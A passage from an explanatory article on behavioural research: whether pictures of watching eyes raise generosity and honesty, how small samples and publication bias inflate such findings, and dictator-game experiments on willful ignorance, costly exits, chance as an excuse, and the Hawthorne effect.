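In the ordinary dictator game, the differences between groups were not significant, and those who had emptied their minds gave the most. In the second game, participants considered 24 offers to give up some money so that a charity would receive a certain amount. Those who had imagined eyes accepted significantly more of these offers than either other group.

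Imagining eyes also made people feel more watched than emptying their minds did, but this feeling did not explain who helped the charity. Lv, Zhang and Shen conclude that imagined eyes may remind people of their own standards instead of making them worry about their reputation. Alternatively, participants may have guessed what the experimenters wanted, since an instruction to imagine being watched is much less subtle than a poster. An earlier experiment by the same researchers found no difference between imagined eyes and imagined flowers. The groups were small and only one of the two games gave a positive result, so the finding is weak evidence until a larger experiment repeats it.

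### How a false effect can survive

Small experiments can keep producing evidence for an idea even if it is wrong. Suppose that eyes have no effect and that researchers call a result significant when chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. One test then has a 5% chance of a false positive, and ten independent tests have about a 40% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Researchers can easily reach ten tests by looking at both the average gift and the share of people who gave, separately for men and women and for male and female eyes.

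In the first experiment in Northover's thesis, women who saw a man's face judged it more wrong to keep the money from a lost wallet than other women did (p = 0.006). Northover had not expected this and had no explanation for it. A second experiment, with 600 participants, repeated the test and found no sign of a difference among the women (p = 0.96). Northover concluded that the first result was a false positive, which is unsurprising given the number of tests. If the first experiment had been published alone, the effect of male faces on women might have been counted as another moderator of the eye effect.

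Many of the published moderators, the conditions said to change the effect of eyes, have never been retested. Northover's account for SPSP lists findings that eyes affect only men, only generosity to one's own group, only people who are not angry, only people who are especially conscious of how they appear in public, and only people who see the eyes briefly. In one study eyes seemed to have a stronger effect when few people were around, and in another when many were. Seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways, so almost any failed experiment will differ from a successful one in some respect that could explain the failure.

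Small samples also exaggerate the effects that researchers find. If about 70% of people give without eyes and each group has 50 people, the groups must differ by about 18 percentage points for the result to be significant. If eyes raised the share of givers by 6 points, as in Nettle and colleagues' pooled data, every significant result in an experiment of this size would overstate the effect about threefold. Other researchers would then plan their experiments around the inflated figure and use too few people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 73.4% to 79.4%, an experiment needs about 780 people in each group, nearly as many as the seven pooled studies had in total.

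Moderators are even harder to test. To find out whether eyes have a larger effect with a generous norm than without one, researchers have to compare two differences, which takes about four times as many participants to measure as precisely as the effect of eyes alone. Researchers have often looked for moderators in experiments that were too small to measure even the main effect. Null results from such small experiments are also inconclusive, so they can neither establish nor rule out the watching-eyes effect.

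Nettle himself accepts that the effects in economic games "have not reliably replicated". This doesn't surprise him, because participants in a laboratory already feel that the experimenter is watching, and many of them give generously anyway, so a picture of eyes can add little. He thinks that pictures of eyes may still affect people who don't know they are in an experiment. That is a reasonable defence of his coffee-room study, but it makes Haley and Fessler's result harder to believe. Their students also knew they were in an experiment, and if pictures of eyes have almost no effect in those conditions, the large effect they found in 2005 was probably mostly luck.

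## Pictures of eyes over a coffee-room honesty box and in other public places

The best-known evidence that pictures of eyes affect behaviour outside the laboratory comes from a coffee room at Newcastle University. *Cues of being watched enhance cooperation in a real-world setting* (Bateson, Nettle and Roberts, 2006) studied 48 members of the psychology department, who could make their own drinks and pay into an honesty box. A notice at eye height above the box listed prices of 30p for tea, 50p for coffee and 10p for milk. For ten weeks the researchers added a narrow picture above the prices, showing a pair of eyes one week and flowers the next. They used a new picture every week so that no single photograph could account for the result. Nobody reported noticing the purpose, and the room's layout made it unlikely that a colleague would see someone fail to pay.

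Each week the researchers counted the money and divided it by the litres of milk used, their best measure of how many drinks people had made. People paid an average of £0.417 per litre in the weeks with eyes and £0.151 in the weeks with flowers, or 2.76 times as much with eyes. Payments rose every time eyes replaced flowers and fell every time flowers replaced eyes.

People paid very little in either case. If a drink takes 50 ml of milk, a litre makes 20 drinks, which should have brought in at least £6. On that assumption, people paid about 7% of what they owed when they saw eyes and less than 3% when they saw flowers. Some of the milk may have gone into other things, but payments were clearly so low to begin with that a few extra payers could have produced the whole difference.

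### Ten weeks, ten data points

The department had 48 potential drinkers, but the experiment produced only ten measurements, one per week. Everyone saw the same picture each week, and the box held no record of who had paid. Other things could also affect a whole week's payments. A colleague might settle a month of debts with a £5 note, or half the department might be away at a conference. Treating every cup as separate evidence would count one such event many times, so the fair comparison is between five weeks with eyes and five weeks with flowers. Judging by the standard errors Bateson and colleagues report, the true ratio of payments with eyes to payments with flowers could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 5.

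Carbon and Hesslinger (2011), in *Bateson et al.'s (2006) Cues-of-Being-Watched Paradigm Revisited*, object mainly to the strict alternation of pictures. A fortnightly rhythm in attendance or paying habits would look exactly like an effect of the eyes. Choosing the picture at random each week would have made this unlikely. They also note that the ratio of milk to tea and coffee may have varied, and that weekly totals cannot reveal one unusually generous person.

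Their statistical criticism is less damaging. They read the ten values off the published graph and reproduced the original p-value of 0.011, but that analysis assumes that payments vary equally in both conditions. When they corrected for unequal variation, p rose to 0.054. The correction may have been unnecessary, because Bateson and colleagues analysed the logarithms of the payments, which makes equal proportional differences equal in size. Relative to the average payment, the variation was almost the same in both conditions, with a standard error of about 19% of the average in weeks with eyes and 20% in weeks with flowers.

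Carbon and Hesslinger also ran four tests that make fewer assumptions, and only the Mann-Whitney test gave a significant result (p = 0.016). It compares every week with eyes to every week with flowers, and in 24 of the 25 pairs, people paid more in the week with eyes. Only four of the 252 ways to label five of the ten weeks as "eyes" would give a result at least this lopsided in either direction. The other three tests are designed to detect differences of any kind and are poor at detecting a simple rise with only ten values. But all these calculations treat the order of the weeks as random, so none of them can rule out a fortnightly rhythm in payments.

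Carbon and Hesslinger also asked 13 people to rate the ten pictures. The box's weekly takings rose with how strongly the picture seemed to observe the raters (r = 0.81) and with how frightening they found it (r = 0.80). But five of the pictures showed eyes and five showed flowers, so almost any quality that distinguishes eyes from flowers would show a similar correlation. The ratings therefore give no particular support to fear as the explanation, and ten weeks of data can reveal little about why people paid.

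Finally, 138 students answered a questionnaire with either eyes or flowers printed on it. One question was whether they would lend notes to a student who had missed three weeks of classes. The eyes made no difference to the answers. This is a poor test of the coffee-room result, because the students knew they were in a study and could answer generously without giving anything away.

### Supermarkets and a museum

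In *Eye Images Increase Charitable Donations*, Powell, Roberts and Nettle (2012) put a pair of cartoon eyes on three of the six charity buckets at the checkouts of a supermarket in north-east England, and a row of three stars on the other three. Over 11 weeks, the buckets with eyes collected an average of £7.90 per thousand customers, and those with stars £5.48. The paper reports that the eyes increased donations by 48%, although these averages imply 44%. The increase was 59% in weeks when a checkout was quiet and 28% in weeks when it was busy.

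Powell and colleagues treated each bucket in each week as a separate observation, which gave them 66. However, the stickers stayed on the same buckets for all 11 weeks, so a bucket in a better position would have collected more every week. The evidence really comes from six buckets. Swapping the stickers each week would have solved the problem. The researchers also accept that the eyes may only have made people notice the bucket.

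Powell and colleagues think the eyes made a difference because people want to look like attractive partners for future cooperation. Kawamura and Kusumi's first experiment suggested that eyes only make people afraid of breaking a norm, but that would not explain the effect here. Hardly any shoppers give to charity buckets, so a person who walks past breaks no norm.

A much larger experiment found no general effect. In *Do watching eyes affect charitable giving?*, Ekström (2011) put a picture of eyes on machines in Swedish supermarkets where customers return cans and bottles and either keep the refund or give it to charity. Across 38 shops, 12 days and 16,775 choices, the eyes raised donations only on days when relatively few other people were in the shop, by 30%. Powell and colleagues describe this subgroup result correctly in their introduction but say the reverse in their discussion. A positive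 result in one subgroup is weak evidence when the overall result is null, though the supermarket buckets showed a similar pattern. Ekström suggests that earlier studies may have overestimated the effect.

In an experiment at a children's museum in Virginia with over 34,000 visitors, researchers changed the picture on the donation sign every week, using eyes, a nose, a mouth or chairs. Visitors gave more when the sign showed eyes than when it showed chairs, and more than when it showed noses or mouths, combined. This suggests that a general reminder of human beings is not enough to increase donations. In a correction notice, *Correction to*, Kelsey, Vaish and Grossmann (2018) lowered the average for chairs on their chart from 0.011 to 0.008, which makes the contrast with eyes larger. But visitors did not give significantly more for eyes than for mouths alone, and the comparison with noses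 and mouths combined included only seven weeks of eyes and fourteen weeks of the other two.

### Litter and stolen bicycles

Bateson and Nettle's group also hung posters of eyes or flowers in the university cafeteria and recorded who cleared their tables. The experiment lasted 32 days, according to Scientific American's *How the Illusion of Being Observed Can Make You a Better Person*. More people cleared up when the posters showed eyes. According to Powell and colleagues, this happened even when the posters said nothing about litter, so the eyes did not work only by drawing attention to an instruction.

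Francey and Bergmüller (2012), in *Images of Eyes Enhance Investments in a Real-Life Public Good*, studied the same question at bus stops, where a sign asked people to throw away garbage. They questioned some of these people afterwards. Four of the 17 who had waited near pictures of eyes had noticed the sign, compared with 8 of the 13 who had waited near pictures of flowers. Only 5 of the 17 had noticed the eyes, which could mean that people respond to eyes without being aware of them, or could be a reason to doubt that the eyes had any effect.

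Posters cannot hang everywhere that people drop litter, so *Watching eyes on potential litter can reduce littering* (Bateson, Robinson and colleagues, 2015) tested eyes printed on the items people might drop. Eyes have also been used against theft. *Reputation Reminders* (Van Lange and Manesi, 2023) cites a university campus where bicycle thefts fell by 62% after researchers put up pictures of eyes with a written warning that people were being watched. Thieves might reasonably have believed the warning, so the fall does not show what effect the eyes would have had alone.

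### Nettle's defence and the experiments that test it

In 2022 Nettle read two books that cited the coffee-room study as a famous result that had failed to replicate. He replied that, as far as he knew, nobody had ever tried to repeat it. Unlike players in the laboratory games that found no effect, people in the coffee room faced a real task, did not know they were in an experiment, had few real observers around them and seldom behaved well without prompting. Nettle cites positive results from other places that met these conditions, including a Japanese tavern that collected for charity and an anti-littering campaign for dog owners. He cannot repeat the original himself, because his department no longer has a kitchen with an honesty box and his colleagues know about his experiments.

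Nobody seems to have published a direct replication since then either. A 2025 review of the field evidence by Lv and colleagues cited only the original study for honesty boxes.

Nettle is right that a laboratory dictator game cannot refute a result about payments for coffee. He also wrote that he knew of no null result under his four conditions, though he admitted that he had not followed the literature closely. By then, several field experiments had come close to meeting those conditions.

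The closest match to the coffee room is an experiment with unattended newspaper boxes, where most customers did not pay. *Eyes on social norms* (Brudermann, Bartel and colleagues, 2015) tested pictures of eyes and messages about other people's behaviour over a 24-week period. Neither made customers generally honest, although both may have raised the average payment slightly.

Lennon, Grant and Montrose (2017), in *Stylized and Photographic Eye Images Do Not Increase Charitable Donations*, left free cakes on unattended tables at a British college, beside a collection tin and a small picture. The picture was one of four kinds of eye, a geometric shape or a blank. They found no significant difference in the money given per cake between eyes and the other pictures (p = 0.41). But people gave about 14p per cake beside eyes and 10p beside the other pictures, a rise of 43%, which is almost the same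 as the rise in the English supermarket. Much of the increase came from a single design, the "all-seeing eye". With only 48 daily totals and such uneven giving, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of this size.

In *Picturing donations*, Salazar, Neves and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned one of four posters to each three-day period at a marine park in Portugal and counted what 20,944 visitors put in a donation box. A poster of people staring at the viewer brought in the least, 3.6 cents per visitor, compared with 4.1 cents for a poster of children and 6.0 cents each for posters of dolphins and of other ocean wildlife. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.54). Most visitors came in families, so they had plenty of real observers, and the posters showed whole faces instead of close-ups of eyes.

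Manesi and Pollet (2017), in *No Support for the Watching Eyes Effect*, dropped 540 letters in 13 Dutch neighbourhoods, as if someone had lost them. Some envelopes had eyes printed on them, and others had flowers or nothing. Across three experiments, the eyes had no significant effect on how many letters came back, in rich or poor areas. If about 200 of the 540 letters had eyes and about half of all the letters came back, the estimated effect of the eyes would be uncertain by roughly ten percentage points either way.

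| Setting | Few real observers? | Low starting rate? | Result with eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee room | Yes | Yes | 2.76 times as much paid |
| Newspaper boxes | Unclear | Yes | No shift to honesty, perhaps slightly higher payments |
| Free cakes | Unattended table, busy places | Yes | 43% more per cake, not significant |
| Bottle machines | On some days | Yes | No general effect, 30% more on quiet days |
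| Marine park | No | Yes | Lowest of four posters, not significant |
| Lost letters | Unclear | Unclear | No significant effect |

None of these experiments clearly shows that pictures of eyes have no effect under Nettle's conditions, and the results from the cakes and bottle machines are compatible with an increase of 30% or 40%. But none found an increase close to the near-tripling in the coffee room. The newspaper-box experiment is the strongest evidence against that result because, like the coffee-room study, it measured whether people pay for something they have taken.

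Nettle drew up the list of conditions after seeing which experiments had worked, so it is open to question. Van Lange and Manesi have a different list. They think eyes must make people feel less anonymous, hang in uncrowded places, ask little of people and be visible only briefly. Crowding is the only condition on which the two lists clearly agree, and the evidence for it is mixed. In an unplanned analysis of their large online experiment on giving blood, Otsubo and colleagues found that eyes strengthened intentions to donate only among people who had someone else in the room and had not read the essay in favour of donating. This may well be a chance result, but it points in the opposite direction. Asking too much of people does not explain all the failures either. Manesi and Pollet suggest that returning a lost letter takes too much effort, but Lennon and colleagues note that dropping a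 coin in a tin takes very little.

### Two broader summaries

Northover's meta-analyses covered only generosity, but a 2019 meta-analysis of 15 experiments with 2,035 participants found that pictures of eyes reduced the risk of antisocial behaviour by 35%. It concluded that the evidence was good enough to justify putting up such pictures to prevent crime, and noted that security cameras reduce crime by only 16%. That comparison is doubtful, because cameras and posters are rarely tested on the same acts, and littering is very different from breaking into a car.

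Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *How do eye cues affect behaviors?*, collected 216 results from 91 articles on both good and bad behaviour. They found small but significant effects, with a log odds ratio of 0.231 for whether people did something and a *g* of 0.117 for how much they did. The log odds ratio corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.26, which would raise a rate of 50% to about 56%.

The two summaries look further apart than they are, partly because one reports the reduction in bad acts and the other reports an odds ratio. Suppose that 20% of people drop litter when there are no eyes. A 35% reduction would lower this to 13%, but the share who behave well would rise only from 80% to 87%, a relative increase of 9%. That change is equivalent to an odds ratio of 1.67. Wang and colleagues' odds ratio of 1.26 would lower littering only to about 17%, so the summaries still disagree somewhat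 when put on the same scale.

Wang and colleagues' results give little support to the conditions that others have proposed. The type of experiment, the kind of behaviour and how long people saw the eyes made no significant difference. If eyes worked in the field but not in the laboratory, one would expect the type of experiment to matter. But an average over so many different experiments is an imprecise way to test Nettle's claim, and the pooled studies leave out several relevant ones, namely those of the coffee room, the supermarket buckets, the lost letters, the free cakes and the marine park.

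### How much publication bias could explain

A preference for publishing positive results could have inflated the effects in both summaries, though it would have to be severe to create them from nothing. If pictures of eyes had no effect, each experiment would have a 2.5% chance of a significant positive result, so ten such results would require about 400 experiments, probably more than exist. But if each team tried ten independent analyses and reported the best, the chance would rise to about 22%, and 45 experiments would be enough.

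Bias can exaggerate a small real effect much more easily. The 15 experiments on antisocial behaviour averaged 136 participants. If 30% of people misbehave without eyes, an experiment of that size gives a significant result only when eyes appear to cut the rate by about half or more. If eyes really reduce it by 15%, from 30% to 25.5%, every significant result showing a reduction would exaggerate the effect at least threefold, and a summary that included many such results could easily produce an estimate of 35%.

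Wang and colleagues' smaller average effect, a *g* of 0.117, is harder to attribute entirely to selective publication. If eyes had no true effect and each experiment had 50 people per group, producing this average would require researchers to leave unpublished about 85% of the results in which eyes seemed to make people behave worse. Wang and colleagues included theses and unpublished manuscripts, and found no significant difference between published and unpublished results. That counts against such heavy suppression, but unpublished work that can be found may not resemble work that nobody wrote up. The comparison would also miss selective reporting within published articles. Otsubo and colleagues note that few studies of eyes were preregistered. Their own preregistered experiment on giving blood found no overall effect.

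Publication bias therefore probably accounts for much of the 35% reduction and some of the smaller average. Pictures of eyes may still have a small real effect, but it would be far smaller than the one in the coffee room.

Repeating the coffee-room study properly would not take enormous resources. Weekly payments at Newcastle varied by a little under half their average. If other coffee rooms are similar, about 50 weekly totals would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 44%, the size of the supermarket effect. Five coffee rooms could provide these in ten weeks, with the picture in each room chosen at random every week. Detecting a rise of 15% would take more than 300 weekly totals.

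## Choices that let people appear fair without being fair

Other experiments used a real audience instead of a picture of eyes, but gave people a way to be selfish without looking selfish. The recipient or onlookers could see how much each person got, but could not tell whether the person in charge had intended or even caused that result. People who want to seem fair, to others or to themselves, have good reason to use this excuse, while people who want to be fair have no use for it.

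### Choosing not to know

In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Dana, Weber and Kuang used a dictator game with two options. Option A gave the dictator $6 and the recipient $1, while option B gave each of them $5. When dictators could see all these payoffs, 74% chose B.

Other dictators saw their own payoffs but a question mark in place of the recipient's. They knew that they were playing one of two games, each equally likely:

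| Option | Dictator gets | Recipient gets if interests conflict | Recipient gets if interests agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

Dictators who weren't told which game they were playing could find out by clicking a button, free of charge. If their interests conflicted with the recipient's, they faced the same choice as the fully informed dictators, yet only 37% chose B. According to Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, three quarters of those who clicked in this game chose B, while none of those who didn't click did. Across both games, 44% never clicked, according to Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful ignorance in social decisions*, a review of the experiments that followed.

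Willful ignorance means avoiding free information about how a choice affects others, and "moral wiggle room" is the freedom this gives people to act selfishly. The behaviour is odd if people simply like fair outcomes, because a dictator who would give up $1 to get someone else $4 should want to know whether he has the chance.

Kuang and colleagues also tested other excuses for selfishness. *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes a version in which two dictators chose at the same time and the recipient did badly only if both were selfish. Each dictator could tell themselves that the other might prevent this, and each was much more likely to choose selfishly than a dictator deciding alone. In another version, a computer might choose for a dictator who took too long, so the recipient could not be sure who had decided. Kuang and colleagues found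 that dictators were significantly less generous in these versions too.

#### Replications

Clicking takes a little effort and delays the payment, and some people may feel less guilty about failing to act than about acting. Larson and Capra removed these differences by giving each dictator two folders, one marked to reveal the recipient's payoffs and one marked not to, and asking the dictator to open one. They also tried to make the experiment double-blind, with cash in envelopes. Fifty-three percent of the dictators opened the folder that kept them ignorant. When interests conflicted, 22% chose the fair option, compared with 78% of those who had full information.

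The replication is weaker than these percentages suggest, because they represent only two of nine dictators and seven of nine. The published p-value of 0.028 matches a one-sided test for a fall in fairness, and a test for a change in either direction would give about 0.06. The secrecy was also imperfect, because the instructions required dictators to sign for the amount they took with a university ID or Social Security number.

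*Ignorance by choice* (2023), a meta-analysis by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, provides much better evidence. It covers 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. The British Psychological Society notes that eight of the 22 articles it includes were unpublished, which should reduce publication bias. Linh Vu reports, in an account for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, that 55% of people chose altruistically when they knew the consequences and 39% did when they could avoid learning them.

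| Evidence | Fair choice, full information | Fair choice, ignorance possible | Stayed ignorant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuang and colleagues | 74% | 37% | 44% |
| Larson and Capra | 78% | 22% | 53% |
| Vu and colleagues, pooled | 55% | 39% | 40% |

The original experiment therefore gave a good estimate of how many people stay ignorant, but the effect it found on fairness was more than twice the typical one. Both figures depend on the setting. In the 14 published studies that Grossman and Hua could count, between 16% and 73% of people stayed ignorant. In one experiment, far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to choose ignorance actively, and fewer still when the information would appear unless they declined it. Studies in Norway found no effect of the kind Kuang and colleagues had reported.

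### Excuse or inattention

People may fail to click the button that reveals the recipient's payoffs because they are hurrying, bored or confused. In *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* (2026), tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler point out that these people would look selfish even if they were not. While the payoffs are hidden, option A gives the dictator $1 more than option B and the recipient gets $3 on average either way, so a kind person who has overlooked the button has no reason to choose B.

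Suppose, using Vu's pooled averages, that 40% of people miss the button at random and all choose A, while the rest choose as they would with full information. Fair choices would then fall from 55% to 33%, a larger drop than researchers observed. A fall in fairness alone therefore doesn't show that anyone is looking for an excuse.

Vu argues that confusion alone doesn't explain why some people stay uninformed, because people who asked for the information were 7 percentage points more likely to choose altruistically than people who received it without asking. If everyone were equally likely to miss the button for requesting it, this difference would not appear. *Expressive voting versus information avoidance*, an experiment on climate change mitigation, also found less selfishness among people who had chosen to be informed, along with some signs of inattention.

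Selfish people may not ask about the payoffs because they have no use for the information. If the averages are accurate, 60 people in every 100 ask, and about 37 of those 60 then choose fairly. Since 55 in every 100 would choose fairly with full information, about 18 of the 40 who don't ask would have chosen fairly if told the payoffs. We can't tell from the averages whether those 18 avoided the information deliberately or overlooked it.

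Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, separated these explanations by removing the temptation to be selfish. In their control condition, the $6 or $5 went to another participant, so the person choosing had nothing to gain and no selfishness to hide. (Most of their online studies used a tenth of these amounts.) Anyone who still avoided the information must have had another reason. Across six studies with 6,421 people, more people stayed ignorant when their own money was at stake, so concern for image played a part. But it accounted for less than half of the avoidance that researchers would usually attribute to it by subtracting the share of people who are selfish when informed from the share who stay ignorant.

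That estimate may be low for face-to-face settings. Exley and Kessler's participants knew only that the recipients were anonymous people online, so they were mainly protecting their self-image. In the original experiment, the recipient was in the same laboratory session, so dictators may have cared more about what that person would think.

In the 2026 experiment, tho Pesch and colleagues followed the same 878 people through several decisions over ten days. The share who stayed ignorant was 23% when participants divided money between themselves and a charity, 20% when they divided it between two charities, and 13% when one option was simply better for the charities. People who use ignorance as an excuse should stay ignorant only when their own money is at stake, and should be generous when fully informed but selfish when they can avoid the information. Only 21% of those who stayed ignorant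 in the first situation fitted that pattern. Another third stayed ignorant in every situation, which looks more like inattention or lack of interest.

The 21% leaves out people who were selfish with or without the information, some of whom may still have avoided it to feel better about themselves. Inattention also can't explain why, in Grossman and Hua's review, people readily look up the recipient's payoffs once ignorance no longer gives them an excuse, or why some stay ignorant even when it costs them money. A minority of those who fail to look are probably using ignorance as an excuse. Ignorance also reduces blame from others, since Exley and Kessler cite evidence that observers judge a selfish act more harshly if the person knew its consequences.

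### Paying to leave the game

In an ordinary dictator game, a recipient who gets nothing still knows that somebody had money to share. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, let dictators hide this. Forty students at Carnegie Mellon University decided how to divide $10 with an anonymous person in the room, who had not yet heard of the game. The experimenters then unexpectedly offered the dictators the option of taking $9 instead, in which case the other person would get nothing and never learn that there had been a game.

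Leaving with $9 makes no sense for a dictator who cares only about how much money each person gets. A selfish dictator could stay and keep $10, and a kind one could stay, keep $9 and give the recipient $1. Yet 11 of the 40 dictators left with the $9, including 9 who had just decided to give something away.

The dictators who paid to leave the game may have disliked the decision, wanted to escape responsibility or thought the experimenters expected them to take the offer. Dana and colleagues tested these explanations with a private version, in which the recipient would never hear of the game whatever the dictator did. Any gift would arrive with a note thanking the recipient for his time and mentioning an "additional payment". All three explanations apply equally to this version, but almost nobody paid to leave it.

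| Game | Dictators | Took the $9 exit |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient hears of the game unless the dictator leaves, first study | 40 | 11 (28%) |
| Recipient hears of the game unless the dictator leaves, second study | 21 | 9 (43%) |
| Recipient never hears of the game | 24 | 1 (4%) |

The groups were small, but chance would rarely produce a gap as large as 43% versus 4% (p < 0.01). In Japan, Hashimoto, Mifune and Yamagishi later found that some people also exited an ordinary game (*To Be Perceived as Altruistic*).

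Dana and colleagues suggest that people dislike falling short of what they think the recipient expects. In slightly different notation from theirs, a dictator who gives *g* dollars out of 10 has a payoff of

10 − *g* − *a*·|*e* − *g*|

where *e* is the gift he thinks the recipient expects and *a* is how much he minds missing that figure. Suppose that *e* is $5 and *a* is 0.5. Keeping everything is then worth 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 to him, and giving half is worth 5. Leaving is worth 9, because a recipient who knows nothing expects nothing. The formula thus explains why even some dictators who had planned to give nothing paid to leave.

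However, the formula predicts too many exits. With the same expectation of $5, anyone whose *a* is above 0.2 should leave, but two thirds of the dictators stayed. Some of them presumably wanted the recipient to have the money, a motive the formula leaves out. Others may have been embarrassed to take the offer because the experimenters, who had made it, would know.

Across the two studies, 43 dictators in the ordinary game planned a gift, and 17 of them withdrew it by leaving the game. These 17 cared more about not looking mean than about making the recipient better off. The other 26 gave as planned, and 13 of the 24 dictators in the private game also gave something, though the recipient would never know that anyone had been generous.

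People gave less on average in the private game, $1.79 compared with $2.67, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.18). What recipients knew had also made little difference in Koch and Normann's experiment, though the recipients there were strangers picked from a telephone directory, and people may care less about their opinion.

Dana and colleagues cite an older field experiment with the same pattern. In 1973 Samuel Gaertner published a study in which a caller whose voice suggested that he was African American rang white Americans, apparently by mistake, and said he had used his last dime. He then asked them to phone for a tow truck. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help once he had asked, but also more likely to hang up before he could ask.

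### Why so many people give exactly half

In a typical dictator game, 20% to 30% of people give exactly half, and very few give slightly less. Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), in *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, argue that a taste for fairness can't explain this without a wish to look fair as well. In their model, a dictator chooses the share *x* to give away so as to maximise

*U* = *F*(1 − *x*, *m*) + *t*·*G*(*x* − ½)

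The first term covers money and social image. The dictator keeps 1 − *x*, and *m* is how fair the audience thinks he is. The second term is fairness itself: *G* is highest when the recipient gets half and falls as the division moves away from half in either direction. The number *t* is how much this particular dictator cares about fairness. Only he knows his *t*, so the audience has to infer it from his gift. (The fair share need not be a half. It could be lower if, for example, the dictator had earned the money.)

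Suppose first that the audience could read his mind, so that his gift had no effect on *m*. He would then always give less than half, however fair-minded he was, because keeping slightly more than half would gain him money and hardly feel unfair. If unfairness grows with the square of the distance from half, taking an extra 1% of the money is only a hundredth as unfair as taking an extra 10%.

When the audience has to guess a dictator's *t*, he can show that it is high by giving more, but only up to half. Below half, each extra dollar given makes the division more equal, which partly compensates a fair-minded dictator for losing the dollar. He is therefore willing to give more than a less fair-minded person would, and his larger gift sets him apart. Above half, each extra dollar makes the division less equal, which bothers a fair-minded dictator more than anyone else, so a very large gift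 no longer shows that he is fair. People who want to look fairer than others therefore raise their gifts only as far as half. If enough of them care strongly about fairness, their gifts cluster at exactly 50%.

The model also explains why few people give 48% or 49%. A dictator who gave 48% instead of half would keep an extra 2% of the money, but the audience would think him less fair than people who split equally, and the small gain isn't worth that loss of reputation. If people wanted to look generous rather than fair, their gifts would not cluster at half, because those keenest to impress would give more.

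More people should give half when they care more about their image. This fits the finding that more people gave half in games where the dictator and recipient met face to face than in Hoffman and colleagues' double-blind game, where few did.

### When chance may have made the choice

Andreoni and Bernheim tested the model by sometimes letting chance decide the split instead of the dictator. The audience saw what each recipient got but not whether the dictator or chance had decided, so a dictator who gave nothing could hope that people would blame chance.

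How much chance protects a selfish dictator depends on how often it takes over. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 dictators are selfish and would give nothing, while the other 700 would give half. Chance takes over in half of the games and gives the recipient either nothing or the whole sum, equally often. Of the 300 selfish dictators, 150 make their own choice and give nothing, and chance gives nothing in another 75 of their games. Chance also gives nothing in 175 of the fair dictators' games. The audience therefore sees 400 recipients with nothing, of whom 225, or 56%, were paired with a selfish dictator.

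| How often chance takes over | Probability that the dictator is selfish if the recipient gets nothing |
|---|---|
| Never | 100% |
| 25% of games | 75% |
| 50% of games | 56% |
| 75% of games | 42% |

An onlooker who saw no outcome would put the probability that a dictator belonged to the original selfish group at 30%, so when chance takes over in three quarters of games, the onlooker learns little about the dictator from seeing a recipient get nothing. Fair-looking people also have more reason to start giving nothing, which weakens the inference further. If 300 of the 700 did so when chance takes over in half of the games, the probability that a dictator whose recipient got nothing belonged to that group would fall from 56% to 41%.

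The experiment had 59 pairs of students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In each pair, one student, the dictator, decided how to divide $20 with the other. Dictators made choices for games in which chance would replace their decision with a probability of 0%, 25%, 50% or 75%, and they chose only after learning that their own decision would count. For 30 of the pairs, chance gave the recipient $0 or $20, and for the other 29, it gave $1 or $19. At the end, everyone in the room learned who the dictators were and how much each recipient had received.

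Without any intervention by chance, 57% of dictators in the $0 group split the money equally and 30% gave nothing. As chance took over more often, equal splits became rarer and gifts of nothing more common. The results for the $1 group are more revealing:

| Gift when chance gives $1 or $19 | Chance never takes over | Chance takes over in 75% of games |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 17% | 10% |
| $1 | 3% | 48% |
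| $10 | 69% | 34% |

A greedy person would keep the $1 and a fair one would give much more, so neither has a special reason to give exactly $1. Nobody in the $0 group gave $1 under any conditions, so people in the other group most likely chose it because chance might have chosen it too. As the probability that chance would decide rose from 0% to 25%, and again to 50%, fewer people gave half and more gave the amount chance might choose. These shifts were statistically significant, but those beyond 50% were not. Most of the people who wanted to hide a selfish choice seem to have needed no more than a 50% probability that chance would decide.

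About a third of the dictators in the $1 group still split equally when chance took over in 75% of games. Some of them may have wanted credit for being fair. Chance never produced an equal split, so a gift of $10 still proved that the dictator had chosen it. Dictators could get less credit for fairness in Kuang and colleagues' version, where a computer might cut in, because the computer was as likely to pick the fair option as the selfish one.

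## Hand-washing and die rolls measured without the person being seen

In Andreoni and Bernheim's experiment, the other students could not always tell whether the dictator or chance had decided the split, but the researchers recorded every choice. Most experiments on unwatched behaviour have this weakness, because somebody has to measure what people do. Some researchers have avoided it with hidden or automatic recording. Others collect private reports that show how much a group lies without revealing who lied.

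### The factory that gave the Hawthorne effect its name

The Hawthorne effect is an audience effect in which people change their behaviour because they know that researchers or inspectors are observing them. The name comes from the Hawthorne plant, a telephone equipment factory near Chicago, where engineers varied the lighting between 1924 and 1927 to see whether brighter rooms made people more productive. In the usual account, the women who assembled the parts worked faster after every change, even when the engineers dimmed the lights, because they were getting attention.

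Nobody had formally analysed the original Hawthorne data, and most experts thought they no longer existed. Levitt and List (2011), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, recovered them and concluded that the famous descriptions were "entirely fictional". Their 2009 draft shows how easily someone could have seen an effect that wasn't there. The engineers made every lighting change on a Monday, when output rose sharply from its low Saturday level, but it rose just as sharply on Mondays when nobody had changed the lights.

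Output was also 3% to 4% higher during the experiments than before them, but the difference disappeared when Levitt and List allowed for month-to-month changes in each room. The best remaining sign of a Hawthorne effect is that output responded more to artificial light, which the engineers controlled and told the workers about, than to daylight. But a typical change in artificial light altered output by less than 1%.

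Later medical research gives only modest support to the Hawthorne effect as a general effect of taking part in studies. *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* pooled 15 studies of outpatients and healthy people and found an odds ratio of 1.41 (confidence interval 1.13 to 1.75). For the randomised trials among them, the interval was 0.98 to 1.19, so there may have been no effect. People in such trials often know only that a study is going on, whereas a hospital auditor stands nearby and records whether staff follow one particular rule.

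### An auditor in the hallway

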